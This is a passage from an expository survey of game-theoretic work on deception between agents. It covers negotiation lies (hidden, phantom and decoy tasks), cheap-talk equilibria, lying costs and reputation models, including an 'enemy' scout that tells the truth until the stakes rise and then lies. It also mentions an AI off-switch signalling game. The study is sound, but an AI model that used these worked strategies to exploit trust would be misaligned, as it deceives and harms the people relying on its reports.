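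The table shows which lies can benefit the liar when two agents bargain. "Can pay" means that the lie is profitable in at least one encounter in the class, and "never" means that it is profitable in none.

| Deals allowed | Lie | Subadditive | Concave | Modular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Hidden | can pay | can pay | can pay |
| Pure | Phantom | can pay | can pay | never |
| Pure | Decoy | can pay | can pay | never |
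| Mixed | Hidden | can pay | can pay | can pay |
| Mixed | Phantom | never, with a large enough penalty | never | never |
| Mixed | Decoy | can pay | never | never |
| All-or-nothing | Hidden | never | never | never |
| All-or-nothing | Phantom | never, with a large enough penalty | never | never |
| All-or-nothing | Decoy | can pay | never | never |

Hiding a task can benefit an agent under mixed deals, even in a modular domain. In one example, six mailboxes stand at the ends of six separate roads, each of length 1. A and B have five letters each, and four of their addresses are the same. If both are honest, each gains 4. Suppose A instead hides a letter for one of the shared addresses. B also has a letter for that address, so the agents may still agree on a deal that sends A there with probability 3/4. When A goes, it delivers the hidden letter on the same trip, and its gain is 4.5 on average.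 An all-or-nothing deal would have given A only about 3.83, less than honesty, because A would have to make a separate trip for the hidden letter whenever B did the whole job.

### Why concavity removes the gain

A short calculation shows why false tasks fail in concave domains under all-or-nothing deals. Let a and b be the costs of the two agents' own rounds and t the cost of the whole job. For the gains to be equal, A must do the whole job with probability

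p = 1/2 + (a − b) / 2t.

Suppose that A invents a task that appears to add x to its own round and y to the whole job. A skips the false task if it gets the job, so its real cost is still t. The lie therefore pays only if it lowers p, which happens when

t × x < (a − b) × y.

Because the whole job includes A's own round, y is never larger than x in a concave domain, and a − b is never larger than t. The right-hand side therefore can't exceed the left, so the lie can't help.

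In the ring with the shortcut, x is 0, y is 2 and a − b is 2, so the inequality holds. The same condition explains another of Zlotkin and Rosenschein's theorems. If an agent knows only that its own round is longer than the other agent's, inventing a decoy on its route may help it and never hurts it. Unlike A when it hid a letter, the agent doesn't need to know the other's addresses.

The agent with the shorter round would be worse off if it told such a lie. Suppose B, with its round of 4, could find a decoy that added 2 to the whole job but nothing to that round. Its chance of doing the whole job would rise from 5/14 to 7/18, and its gain would fall from 1.5 to about 1.28. The decoy makes the whole job look longer, which brings the lottery closer to even odds. That helps the agent more likely to do the job and hurts the other.

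### Blocks that move for both agents

If postman A hides a letter, A has to deliver it, because the other postmen can't deliver a letter they haven't been given. In other settings, one agent's actions can achieve another's goal by accident, so A may not have to do a task it hides. Zlotkin and Rosenschein show this in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* with agents that rearrange blocks on a table. The table has a few numbered slots, and picking up or putting down a block counts as one unit of work.

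In a cooperative encounter, both agents can reach their goals and neither does worse than it would alone. In one example, A wants a black block on top of a gray one in slot 2, and B wants a white block on top of a gray one in slot 1. Each agent would need 8 operations to reach its goal alone, but together they can reach both goals in 8 operations, with one agent doing 2 and the other doing 6. Honest agents toss a coin for the 2-operation role, and each saves 4 operations on average.

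A then claims that any block will do under the black one. If that were true, A could reach its goal alone in 2 operations, so it won't accept a deal that requires more than 2 from it. B does the other 6 and gains 2. The only arrangement that satisfies both B's goal and A's claimed goal also satisfies A's real goal, so A reaches its real goal in 2 operations and gains 6. This lie works under all the kinds of deal in the paper.

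An agent can still gain by lying in a conflict encounter, where the agents can't both get everything they want on acceptable terms. Suppose A wants a certain block in slot 1 and B wants it in slot 3, while both want to reverse a stack in slot 4. Honest agents reverse the stack together and toss a fair coin to decide where the block goes, for an average gain of 2 each. If A pretends not to care which slot the reversed stack stands in, its goal appears to take less work, and the protocol gives A a 4/7 chance of winning the toss to compensate. A's average gain rises to about 2.57 and B's falls to about 1.43.

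A can also gain by lying when the two agents have no goal in common. In another example, A and B each want to reverse a different stack and leave the other's alone. A adds a false alternative to its goal. The alternative would take A less work to achieve alone than its real goal, but the real goal takes the pair less work than dealing with the alternative. A again wins the lottery with probability 4/7, and its gain rises from 2 to about 2.57.

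In a compromise encounter, the agents can reach both goals, but at least one has to do more work than it would alone. The deal then depends on how much work each agent is willing to do for its goal, which the paper calls the goal's worth. Worth is a fact about the agent rather than the blocks, but it is just as open to lies. An agent that claims a low worth gets a smaller share of the work, as long as the two claims together still cover the total work in the plan.

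Suppose that either agent could reach its own goal alone at a cost of 4, and the plan that achieves both goals has one role that costs 7 and another that costs 5. A's goal is worth 10 to it, and B's is worth 5.5. In one strategy from the paper, each agent claims that its goal is worth the cost of reaching it alone plus half of the joint plan's extra cost (12 − 8 = 4), unless its true worth is lower. A therefore claims 6, and B claims its true 5.5. The claims add up to 11.5, which is less than the plan's cost of 12, so there is no deal and both get nothing. If A had told the truth, it would have taken the role that costs 7 and gained 3, so understating its worth hurt A even though B believed it.

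Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1991), in *Incomplete Information and Deception in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, had already examined these three kinds of encounter in a restricted blocks domain and found that some lies benefit the liar. The later paper offers no protocol that makes honesty the best policy when goals are private. It claims to have one for private worths, but in its own analysis agents end up declaring the lowest worth that will secure a deal.

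All these results are for two agents, so the table doesn't show whether a lie would benefit the liar if two agents could make a deal that left out a third. For larger groups, Zlotkin and Rosenschein refer to separate work on how agents form coalitions.

### A hearer with no choice

In Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee's theory, R2 works out whether R1 had a motive to lie before deciding what to believe. By that standard, the postmen example is open to the objection that B never makes such a decision. The protocol treats A's declaration as true, and B bargains on that basis even if the declaration is suspicious. So "can pay" in the table means that a lie benefits the liar if the hearer acts on it, whether or not a hearer with a choice would do so.

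In the cases marked "never" in the table, A gains nothing by lying if B is honest, so B has the same reason to believe A that R2 had to believe the report of a goal behind the wall. The protocol creates that reason, and B doesn't have to study A's motives. But this works only if the designers of both agents accept the protocol, the agents keep to their deals, and someone can impose the penalties. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee's robots meet without any of these arrangements.

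The objection is stronger for the table entries marked "can pay". Suppose B could reject A's declaration and walk away, leaving each agent to do its own tasks for a gain of zero. The break-even probability is then how likely B must be to accept the lie for it to be worth telling. Here the lie is compared with honesty rather than silence.

| A's lie | A's gain if honest | A's gain if B accepts the lie | Break-even probability | B's gain if it accepts |
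|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden letter, pure deals | 4 | 6 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Phantom letter, pure deals | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Decoy letter, all-or-nothing deals | 1.5 | 1.72 | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| False blocks goal | 4 | 6 | 0.67 | 2 |

Hiding the letter is a safe lie under the protocol, but it would be risky if B could refuse the deal. B gains nothing from that deal, so it would lose nothing by refusing, and A would then lose the 4 it could have had by being honest. The phantom letter and the false blocks goal leave B with a gain of 2, so B might still accept the deal even if it suspected the lie. Of the four lies, the decoy requires the most trust from B to be worth telling, because it adds so little to what A could get honestly.

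## Equilibrium theory: what a hearer who knows the sender's motives will believe

Whether the negotiation lies benefited the liar depended on how likely B was to accept them, and the protocol gave no way to work that out. Equilibrium theory derives that likelihood from what the hearer knows about the sender's motives. It depends mainly on how closely the two agents' interests agree.

### Opposed interests

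Suppose food is equally likely to be in either of two fields, and a forager knows which one. A rival can search only one field. If the rival picks the right field, it gets the food. Otherwise, the forager keeps it. Before the rival chooses, the forager tells it that the food is in one of the fields.

The forager can keep the food every time by naming the empty field to a rival that believes whatever it hears, or by telling the truth to a rival that always does the opposite of what it hears. A hearer that disbelieves everything is therefore as easy to steer as one that believes everything, provided the sender knows which it is facing.

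The rival can ignore the forager and toss a coin, which finds the food half the time whatever the forager says. The forager can name the same field wherever the food is, which leaves the rival to guess. Each agent can therefore guarantee itself a half, and since one agent's gain is the other's loss, neither can get more in equilibrium. The forager would also get a half by saying nothing, so lying gains it nothing. Economists call an equilibrium in which the hearer's action doesn't depend on the message a babbling equilibrium.

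Talk can fail to inform even when interests are not completely opposed. A seller, for example, may want the highest possible price whatever the quality of the goods. If two messages brought different prices, no such seller would send the one that brought less. Every message that these sellers actually send must therefore bring the same price, the one a buyer would pay knowing only the average quality.

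These arguments apply only to cheap talk. A poker player who raises on a weak hand puts money at risk, and the opponent can't ignore the raise because it changes the stakes. Sobel points out that deception is typical in equilibrium when an informed player acts in view of an opponent with directly opposed interests and the players randomise.

### Shared interests

If both agents want the same thing, the hearer will do what it thinks is best for the sender. The truth helps it judge what is best, so a lie can't improve on the truth unless one of them reasons badly.

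Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, analyse a case of this kind. A robot's only aim is to satisfy a human's preferences, but it doesn't know what they are. The human sends it a list of her choices between pairs of options, such as risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The robot estimates her tastes from the list, then chooses whether to cook a new recipe without asking, keep to the old one, or ask her, in which case she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Her message describes her tastes rather than her surroundings, but like a message about the environment, it doesn't change the facts it describes.

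Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) conclude in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that an honest message is always her best choice, because a false list can only make the robot worse at pleasing her. They then describe an exception. Suppose the old recipe is worth 5 to her and the new one 6, but a passing mood will make the new one seem worth only 4 when she has to choose. If she reports her tastes honestly, the robot may cook the new recipe without asking. If she falsely reports that she prefers the old one, she gets the meal she would have chosen in that mood. This exception requires her to know in advance what her mood will be.

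This lie raises her payoff from 4 to 5 if it is judged by her mood, but lowers it from 6 to 5 if it is judged by her underlying tastes, which the robot's own payoff measures. Benavoli and colleagues expect honesty to be best if the two meet repeatedly, because the lie's advantage depends on the noise in a single encounter, but they leave the proof to later work.

A mistake by the hearer can also make a lie useful. Suppose the hearer wrongly suspects a partner of exaggerating and takes 10 off every number it hears. If the true number is 40, the partner can say 50, and the hearer will believe the true number and act on it, which benefits them both. If the hearer later learns to trust its partner and stops subtracting, the same lie will mislead it and harm them both.

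### Partly shared interests

Many senders want nearly the same thing as the hearer. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, found that in equilibrium such a sender, using cheap talk, in effect reports only which of several intervals the state lies in.

Their standard example has a state ω that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Suppose ω is the fraction of a site that needs clearing. A scout robot (the sender) sees the site and sends a message to a second robot (the hearer), which chooses the amount of equipment a to bring. The hearer wants the amount to match the work, so its loss is (a − ω)². The scout doesn't have to transport the equipment and would like a little extra, so its loss is (a − ω − b)². The bias b is the distance between the action the sender wants and the action that is best for the hearer.

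The scout can't convey the exact state. If the hearer took its reports at face value, the scout would add b to each one. If the hearer learned to subtract b, the scout would add 2b, and so on. A vaguer report can still be credible, because a scout that can choose only between "a little work" and "a lot of work" has to exaggerate a great deal or not at all.

Suppose the scout reports only which interval the state is in. The hearer's best action is then the midpoint of that interval. At the boundary between two intervals, the scout must be indifferent between them, or scouts just to one side would misreport. Let the boundary be at t, with an interval of length L₁ below it and one of length L₂ above it. The midpoints are t − L₁/2 and t + L₂/2. The scout's ideal action at the boundary is t + b, and it must lie halfway between them:

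t + (L₂ − L₁)/4 = t + b, so L₂ = L₁ + 4b.

Each interval is therefore longer than the one below it by 4b. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, a test of language models built on this game, set out what follows. If there are N intervals, their lengths must add up to 1, so the first has length

L₁ = (1 − 2bN(N − 1)) / N.

This has to be positive, which limits how many intervals there can be. The maximum is

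−1/2 + (1/2)√(1 + 2/b), rounded up to a whole number.

| Bias b | Maximum number of intervals |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 |
| 0.04 | 4 |
| 0.08 | 3 |
| 0.12 | 2 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 |

When a scout wants the hearer to take an action a quarter of the scale higher than the hearer would prefer, there is only one interval, and the scout's message conveys nothing.

If b is 0.12, there can be two intervals. The first has length (1 − 0.48)/2 = 0.26, so the intervals run from 0 to 0.26 and from 0.26 to 1. The hearer brings 0.13 after a low report and 0.63 after a high one. At the boundary, the scout would like 0.26 + 0.12 = 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both amounts, so it is indifferent between the two reports. At 0.2 it would like 0.32, which is closer to 0.13, and at 0.3 it would like 0.42, which is closer to 0.63. The scout therefore has no reason to lie about which interval the state is in.

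The boundary between low and high reports can't be in the middle of the scale. If it were, the hearer would bring 0.25 after a low report and 0.75 after a high one. A scout that saw 0.4 would want 0.52, which is closer to 0.75, so it would report "high", as would every scout that saw a state between 0.38 and 0.5. In equilibrium, the boundary is low enough that no scout gains by misreporting. As a result, a low report is more precise than a high one. A scout that wants extra equipment has little reason to understate the work, so the hearer can rely more on a low report.

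The average losses show what the scout's bias costs the two of them:

| What the hearer learns | Hearer's average loss | Scout's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.083 | 0.098 |
| Which of the two intervals | 0.035 | 0.050 |
| The exact state | 0 | 0.014 |

The freedom to lie harms the scout as well as the hearer, because the scout would do best if it could bind itself to tell the exact truth. Its loss would then be b², or 0.0144, because the hearer would always guess correctly but never give it the extra equipment. Sobel notes that in a wide class of such games, a sender that has not yet learned the state would rather have a fully informed hearer than any equilibrium that cheap talk allows.

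### What exaggeration earns

Suppose the scout has to give a number, and it reports either the true state or the state plus b. A credulous hearer acts on the number as it stands. A discounting hearer knows about the scout's bias and subtracts b. The scout's loss is:

| Scout's report | Credulous hearer | Discounting hearer |
|---|---|---|
| The state, ω | b² | 4b² |
| The state plus b | 0 | b² |

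If the scout reports honestly, a credulous hearer brings ω, which is b less than the scout wants. If the scout exaggerates, the same hearer brings exactly what the scout wants. A hearer that discounts the report brings ω when the scout exaggerates and ω − b when the scout is honest. The honest scout then gets 2b less than it wants, for a loss of 4b². When b is 0.12, that loss is 0.0576, compared with a loss of b², or 0.0144, when the hearer brings ω.

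A scout that exaggerates by the amount its hearer expects does no better than an honest scout whose hearer believes it because, as Hasani Balyani and colleagues point out, the hearer can undo the exaggeration. But if the scout stopped exaggerating while the hearer went on discounting, the scout's loss would quadruple. The hearer would suffer too, since it would bring b too little. Honesty benefits neither of them unless the hearer knows that the scout has changed.

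The exaggeration also has no stopping point. If the hearer subtracts b, the scout would do better to add 2b, which would reduce its loss to zero. If the scout adds x and the hearer subtracts y, the scout's best choice is x = y + b and the hearer's is y = x. Both can't hold when b is above zero, so something else has to stop the escalation, such as the top of the scale or a penalty for false claims.

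A lie is also obvious when it exceeds the top of the scale. A scout that sees 0.95 and adds 0.12 reports 1.07, and the hearer knows that nobody can clear more than the whole site. The scout could avoid this by capping its reports at 1, but then several states would produce the same report of 1, and the hearer could no longer recover the truth from it by subtracting 0.12.

### How many liars a hearer tolerates

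A hearer can't correct a true-or-false claim, such as a warning that a road is flooded, by subtracting some amount from it. False warnings, like the forager's false report of an empty field, work only while few enough senders give them.

Let p be the chance that the claim is true before the hearer receives it, and let t be the lowest probability at which the hearer will act as the sender wants. Suppose that senders always make the claim when it is true, and that a share s of them also make it when it is false. By Bayes's rule, the hearer then puts the chance that the claim is true at

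p / (p + (1 − p)s).

The hearer acts if this is at least t, which rearranges to

s ≤ p(1 − t) / ((1 − p)t).

Suppose that 100 delivery robots are each on a different road, that 30 of the roads are flooded, and that every robot wants its rivals to keep off its road. A rival takes a detour if it thinks a road is at least 50% likely to be flooded. With p = 0.3 and t = 0.5, the limit is 0.15/0.35, or 43%. So 30 of the 70 robots on dry roads can falsely report a flood, and rivals will still act on all 60 warnings even though half are false.

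The limit falls quickly if the hearer needs to be surer before it acts, or if the claim was less likely to begin with:

| Chance the claim is true beforehand | Hearer acts at 50% | Hearer acts at 80% | Hearer acts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 2.8% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 43% | 11% | 2.3% |
| 60% | everyone | 38% | 7.9% |

Where the table has "everyone", the hearer would have acted without hearing anything, so a lie gains the sender nothing either. Lies are most useful when the hearer is already close to acting.

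A false warning harms other senders too. If a 31st robot on a dry road reports a flood, the chance that a warning is true falls just below half, and the rivals stop taking detours. All 31 liars then fail to divert them, and so do the 30 robots whose roads are flooded. Even with 30 liars, the warnings don't help a rival, because it does equally well by heeding them or ignoring them.

If lying carries no penalty, nothing limits the number of liars to 30. Each robot on a dry road has an incentive to give a false warning, so all 70 do, and nobody heeds the warnings. The tolerance benefits liars only if enough other senders are honest for some other reason. If designers built 40 of the robots on dry roads never to lie, the other 30 can all lie successfully. Sobel describes a model by John Morgan and Phillip Stocken with the same feature. The hearer doesn't know whether the sender is biased, which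 leaves more room for deception than if every sender were biased.

A penalty for lying can also limit the number of liars, but it removes the benefit of lying. Suppose a robot gains 10 if its rival detours and loses 2 whenever it lies. In equilibrium, 30 robots lie and the rivals detour after 20% of warnings, which they are willing to do because detouring and ignoring a warning give them the same expected payoff. Each liar then gets 0.2 × 10 − 2 = 0 on average, the same as if it had stayed silent. Lying breaks even at this 20% rate, and the rivals detour at the same rate after honest warnings.

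### A lie that everyone expects

By Sobel's definitions, a false flood warning is both a lie and a deception. It deceives because a robot on a dry road could have said "dry" and left the rival certain of the truth. A hearer can therefore be deceived even if it reasons perfectly and knows how often others lie. The rival here knows exactly how many robots lie, and its estimate of 50% is correct for warnings in general.

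If the hearer correctly discounts an exaggeration like the scout's, the message neither deceives nor does damage. In Sobel's terms, a message does damage if the sender could have said something else that would have led the hearer to a better decision. A false flood warning does damage if the rival takes the detour, because the dry road would have been the better choice.

The forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* asks whether a false signal still counts as deceptive once its victims expect it. Its example is a predator that copies the mating signal of its prey. If mates and predators are equally likely to send the signal, it no longer helps the prey tell them apart, and it doesn't move the prey's beliefs in the wrong direction. Under Sobel's definition, the predator still deceives the prey if another signal available to it would have made the prey more suspicious.

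Equilibrium theory predicts more about how much the hearer learns than about whether the scout lies. In the two-interval equilibrium, whenever the state is above 0.26, the scout might say "the state is above 0.26", which is true though vague, or "exactly 0.9", which is nearly always false. A hearer that understands the habit brings 0.63 in either case, and each agent's payoff is the same whichever message the scout uses. Sobel shows that any equilibrium of a game like this can arise with honest messages, and any equilibrium in which the hearer responds to the messages can also arise with false ones.

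Some assumptions favour exaggeration. Sobel describes a result from his work with the economist Navin Kartik, which assumes that senders never make lower claims in higher states and that hearers never take lower actions in response to higher claims. If the players also rule out, step by step, strategies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse, senders use only the highest claims available. The hearer isn't fooled, even though no sender reports honestly.

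### Lying costs and credulous hearers

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds a penalty that grows with the size of the lie. The penalty may be an auditor's fine for a false tax return, the time a manager spends falsifying accounts, or the sender's own dislike of lying. A sender that expects to meet the same hearer again also risks losing the hearer's trust, which models of repeated exchange treat separately.

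A penalty of this kind can stop the scout's escalation. Suppose that adding x to the truth costs the scout kx², where k measures how severe the penalty is, and that the scale has no ends. If the hearer subtracts y, the scout's total loss is

(x − y − b)² + kx².

This is smallest when kx = b + y − x. In equilibrium the hearer subtracts the right amount, so y = x and

x = b/k.

If b is 0.12 and k is 1, the scout adds 0.12 to the true state and the hearer subtracts 0.12 from the report. The hearer learns the exact state, and the scout's loss is b² + b²/k = 0.0288. An honest scout would avoid the penalty, but the hearer would still subtract 0.12, raising the scout's loss to 0.0576. If k were only 0.25, the scout would add 0.48 and lose 0.072. A weaker penalty leaves the scout worse off because the hearer expects larger exaggerations and the scout has to make them.

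Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) proved that, on a scale with no upper limit, even a very small penalty for lying allows an equilibrium in which the hearer learns the exact state. Kartik later showed that an upper limit prevents this. Senders in low states exaggerate by different amounts, and the hearer can infer the true state from each claim. But above some state, exaggeration has reached the top of the scale, and every sender makes the highest claim. If the penalty is severe, only senders in the very highest states do this, and most claims are nearly true. If it is slight, most senders make the highest claim, and the equilibrium resembles the intervals of cheap talk.

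A credulous hearer can restrain a sender in much the same way. Suppose the scout knows that a fraction q of hearers are credulous, but not which ones. If it exaggerates too much, the credulous ones will bring even more equipment than it wants. Kartik shows that this works like a lying cost with k = q/(1 − q), except that the cost is lowest when the scout claims ω + b, which leads a credulous hearer to do exactly what the scout wants, rather than when it tells the truth.

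With quadratic losses and an unlimited scale, the scout ends up adding b/q. The discounting hearers subtract all of it. The credulous ones overshoot the scout's own ideal unless every hearer is credulous. The scout's average loss works out at b²(1 − q)/q, compared with b² if it could bind itself to tell the truth and all its hearers knew it. For a bias of 0.12:

| Share of credulous hearers | Scout adds | Scout's average loss | Credulous hearer's loss | Scout's loss if bound to the truth |
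|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.0576 | 0.36 | 0.0144 |
| 50% | 0.24 | 0.0144 | 0.0576 | 0.0144 |
| 80% | 0.15 | 0.0036 | 0.0225 | 0.0144 |

The scout benefits from being able to lie only if more than half of its hearers are credulous. If fewer are, it would do better under a rule that forced it to be honest. But it would do worse if it became honest on its own, because the other hearers would go on subtracting 0.24 from its reports. With half of its hearers credulous, it would then lose 0.072 on average, five times what it loses by exaggerating. Experiments with people give some idea of how many hearers are credulous in practice.

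### When the language is imprecise

A penalty for false statements requires a standard of truth, which may itself be imprecise. *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) gives the example of a job applicant whose grades and degrees are an imperfect guide to her ability. An inflated account of her credentials might give an employer a better idea of what she can do than a literally true one, which might mislead.

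In this model, the sender always wants the hearer to believe the state is higher. It incurs a lying cost that grows with the distance between its report and the literally correct one, and a deception cost that grows with the distance between the hearer's resulting belief and the sender's own. A higher lying cost reduces exaggeration but makes the sender stick closely to the imprecise language, so the hearer learns less. A higher deception cost makes the sender correct for the flaws in the language, so the hearer learns more. It also increases exaggeration, because the hearer expects more informative reports and responds to them more strongly, which gives the sender more reason to inflate them.

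Their formulas give a sense of the size of these effects. Suppose that the sender knows the state exactly, that the state and the error in the language each have a standard deviation of 1, and that the weight on the deception cost is 1:

| Weight on the lying cost | Average exaggeration | Hearer's remaining uncertainty | Sender's average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 48% | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 28% | 0.38 |
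| 0.1 | 9.1 | 1% | 4.2 |

The third column gives the variance that remains after the hearer receives the report, as a percentage of the original variance. As the penalty for a lie of a given size approaches zero, the hearer learns almost everything, but the exaggeration and the sender's total penalty grow without limit. At zero, reports of this kind convey nothing, because nothing ties them to their literal meaning. A sender that could refuse to report would probably do so long before the penalty for lying got that low.

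Bertomeu and Cheynel find that penalising deception heavily while tolerating some false statements produces almost fully informative reports with the smallest penalty to the sender. In the example, that penalty approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. This depends on the hearer knowing how heavily deception and false statements are each penalised, and correcting for the exaggeration. An employer who took the reports in the bottom row at face value would overrate applicants by about nine standard deviations on average.

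## Models of repeated exchange: earning trust, spending it and being found out

A sender that will meet the same hearer again has more reason to be honest than one in a single exchange, because a hearer that catches it lying may ignore it later. But an honest record also makes the hearer easier to deceive, so a sender with bad motives may tell the truth until more is at stake, then lie.

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models an agent that must decide whether to trust another whose motives it doesn't know. The other agent becomes credible by repeatedly supplying accurate and valuable information, not by claiming to be reliable. In some situations, it then does best to exploit that credibility.

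### An enemy that tells the truth

An example with illustrative numbers shows when a scout gains by waiting to lie. The scout meets a hearer on two days. Each day, food is equally likely to be in either of two fields, and the scout knows which one has it. The scout names a field, the hearer searches one, and by evening the hearer knows whether the scout told the truth. The food is worth 2 on the first day and 10 on the second.

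The scout may be a friend, which wants the hearer to find the food and always tells the truth. It may instead be an enemy, which gets the food itself if the hearer searches the wrong field. The hearer thinks the probability that the scout is a friend is 0.6.

On the second day an enemy lies, because there are no later days on which a good reputation would help it. The hearer still does best to follow the advice, which is right 60% of the time, and the enemy gets 10. If the hearer has already caught the enemy lying, the two are back in the game of opposed interests, where talk is useless and each gets half the food on average, or 5 for the enemy.

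Lying on the first day therefore gives the enemy 2 + 5 = 7, while telling the truth first and lying later gives it 0 + 10 = 10. With stakes of v₁ and v₂, waiting pays if

v₂ > v₁ + v₂/2, which means v₂ > 2v₁.

The hearer gets 2 on the first day and an average of 6 on the second, for an average total of 8. That is better than the average total of 6 it would get by guessing on both days, although a hearer that has met an enemy ends up with only 2.

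Suppose the hearer thinks there is only a 0.3 chance that the scout is a friend. If every enemy told the truth on the first day, a true report would be no evidence of friendship, and the hearer would have no reason to follow the scout on the second. In equilibrium, the enemy tells the truth on the first day with probability 3/7. First-day reports are then true 60% of the time, so the hearer follows them. Because some enemies lie on the first day, a true report raises the chance of a friend from 0.3 to 0.5. That is just enough to make the hearer willing to follow the second report, which it does 70% of the time. The enemy's expected payoff is 7 whether it lies on the first day or waits until the second.

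### How much to risk on a stranger

A hearer can sometimes decide how much depends on each day's advice. Suppose it divides the same total of 12 between the two days, with the chance of a friend back at 0.6:

| Worth on day 1 | Worth on day 2 | What an enemy does on day 1 | Enemy gets | Hearer gets on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | Tells the truth | 10 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 8 | Either | 8 | 8.8 |
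| 6 | 6 | Lies | 9 | 8.4 |
| 10 | 2 | Lies | 11 | 7.6 |

If the first day is worth 2, the enemy tells the truth that day and then deceives the hearer about the remaining 10. A first day worth 10 exposes every enemy, but too late to save most of the food. The hearer does best when the second day is worth exactly twice the first, which gives the enemy only just enough reason to wait before lying.

If the stakes are 6 on both days, a scout that tells the truth on the first day is certainly a friend, and its advice brings the hearer 6 on the second day. Advice from a new scout with a 0.6 chance of being a friend would bring only 3.6. Sobel sees this kind of credibility as a reason for long-term arrangements even without a binding contract.

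### Whether the lie comes to light

The scout and the hearer may never meet again, and the hearer may never learn that the scout lied. Let r be the chance of a second meeting and d the chance that a first-day lie comes to light. An enemy that lies on the first day puts r × d × v₂/2 at risk, and it tells the truth that day only if this exceeds v₁. With stakes of 2 and 10, r × d must be above 0.4, so the enemy delays its lie if both chances are 0.7 (a product of 0.49) but lies on the first day if both are 0.6 (0.36).

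False promises are often easier to expose than false descriptions of the world. *A reputation for honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2022) models a patient player that announces its intended action to a succession of short-lived opponents and builds a reputation for honesty rather than for any particular action. Anyone who sees the action can compare it with the announcement. A false description is exposed only if the hearer learns what the world was like, and a rival that the forager has sent away from a full field may never find out that it was full.

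Even a friendly sender can be tempted to lie. In *How to Do Things with Words*, Gmytrasiewicz (2020) imagines a man called Joe who tells a friend that it is 45 degrees Fahrenheit outside when it is 60. The friend comes out of the hotel in a warm coat and hat. Joe finds this hilarious, but the friend may get back at him and never believe him again.

Suppose the prank is worth 5 to Joe, and each later morning on which the friend trusts him is worth 1. If the chance of another morning is always r, the mornings Joe puts at risk are worth r/(1 − r) on average. They are worth 9 when r = 0.9, so Joe does better to tell the truth, but only 4 when r = 0.8, so he does better to play the prank. The friend therefore has reason to trust Joe when there will be chances to punish him for lying, but should check the temperature if about to leave town.

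### The tiger game

Joe can weigh up a prank only if he can predict how his friend's beliefs will change. Gmytrasiewicz's framework for making such predictions extends the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard method of planning under uncertainty. A POMDP agent can't see the state of the world directly, so it assigns a probability to each possible state, revises these probabilities after each observation, and chooses actions by their expected payoff over the steps ahead.

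Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, illustrate the method with a game in which an agent faces two doors. Behind one is a prize worth 10, and behind the other is a tiger, which costs the agent 100. The agent can open a door, or it can pay 1 to listen for a growl, but it mistakes the side 15% of the time. If the tiger is on the left with probability p, opening the right-hand door has an expected payoff of

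10p − 100(1 − p).

This is better than the −1 from listening if p is above 0.9. From even odds, one growl on the left raises p to 0.85 and a second raises it to 0.97, so an agent that applies this threshold needs two matching growls before it opens a door.

If another agent is also opening doors, an ordinary POMDP can treat it only as noise. In the interactive version, each agent has beliefs about the other agent as well as the tiger, with models nested inside models as in the 1993 recursive method. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi add learning from observations and planning over several steps. Each agent chooses its best response to what it predicts the other will do, so the method does not need to select among equilibria.

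### Messages from friends and foes

Gmytrasiewicz then lets the agents communicate. A message is an action for the sender and an observation for the hearer. It changes only the hearer's beliefs, not the tiger's location. To interpret the message by Bayes's rule, the hearer combines its earlier beliefs with estimates of how well informed the sender is and how likely a sender with given beliefs and motives is to send that message. The hearer estimates this likelihood by assuming that the sender tends to choose messages that serve its own interests.

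In his cooperative example, each agent gets 20 if both open the door with the gold and loses 50 if both open the door with the tiger. If they open different doors, each loses 100. Growls are now only 60% accurate. An agent that hears growls only from the left needs seven to become 94% sure the tiger is there. If the agents also exchange honest reports of their beliefs and the reports agree, each can reach 94% after four growls of its own. This saves three rounds of listening, each of which would reduce an agent's payoff by 2. Neither agent has a motive to lie, because each needs the other to choose correctly.

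The hearer has to read the same message differently if the sender may be a foe. Suppose, as a simple case, that a foe always reports the opposite of the growl it heard. A hearer that has heard two growls from the left puts the chance that the tiger is there at 0.69. It now receives a message that the sender has heard a growl from the left too:

| Chance that the sender is a friend | Hearer's belief that the tiger is on the left |
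|---|---|
| 100% | 0.77 |
| 80% | 0.74 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 20% | 0.64 |
| 0% | 0.60 |

When the hearer's trust in the sender is at 50%, the message has no effect. Below that, the message makes the hearer less confident in what it states. If the hearer is certain that the sender is a foe of this kind, the sender's messages are as useful as a friend's, so a foe does better to mix truth with lies.

The hearer can also revise its opinion of the sender. Gmytrasiewicz points out that messages that disagree with the hearer's own observations make it more likely that the sender is not a friend. But an honest sender with poor hearing also makes many false reports. Suppose the hearer starts out 80% sure that the sender is a friend and always learns afterwards where the tiger was. If growls are 60% accurate, it takes four false reports in a row to bring the hearer's trust below 50%, but if they are 85%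 accurate, it takes only one. A liar can therefore keep the hearer's trust for longer in a setting where honest senders often make mistakes.

### Who can lie to whom

In Gmytrasiewicz's model, whether an agent lies depends on how it models the hearer. The simplest hearer is a literal listener, which has no model of any other agent and so never asks why someone sent a message. It averages the message with what it already believed:

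new belief = (1 − β) × old belief + β × message,

where β is the weight it gives to messages. A sender that reasons one level deeper can predict this response, and if its interests conflict with the hearer's, it may find that a lie pays. A hearer that reasons one level deeper than that sender can predict the lie and discount the message.

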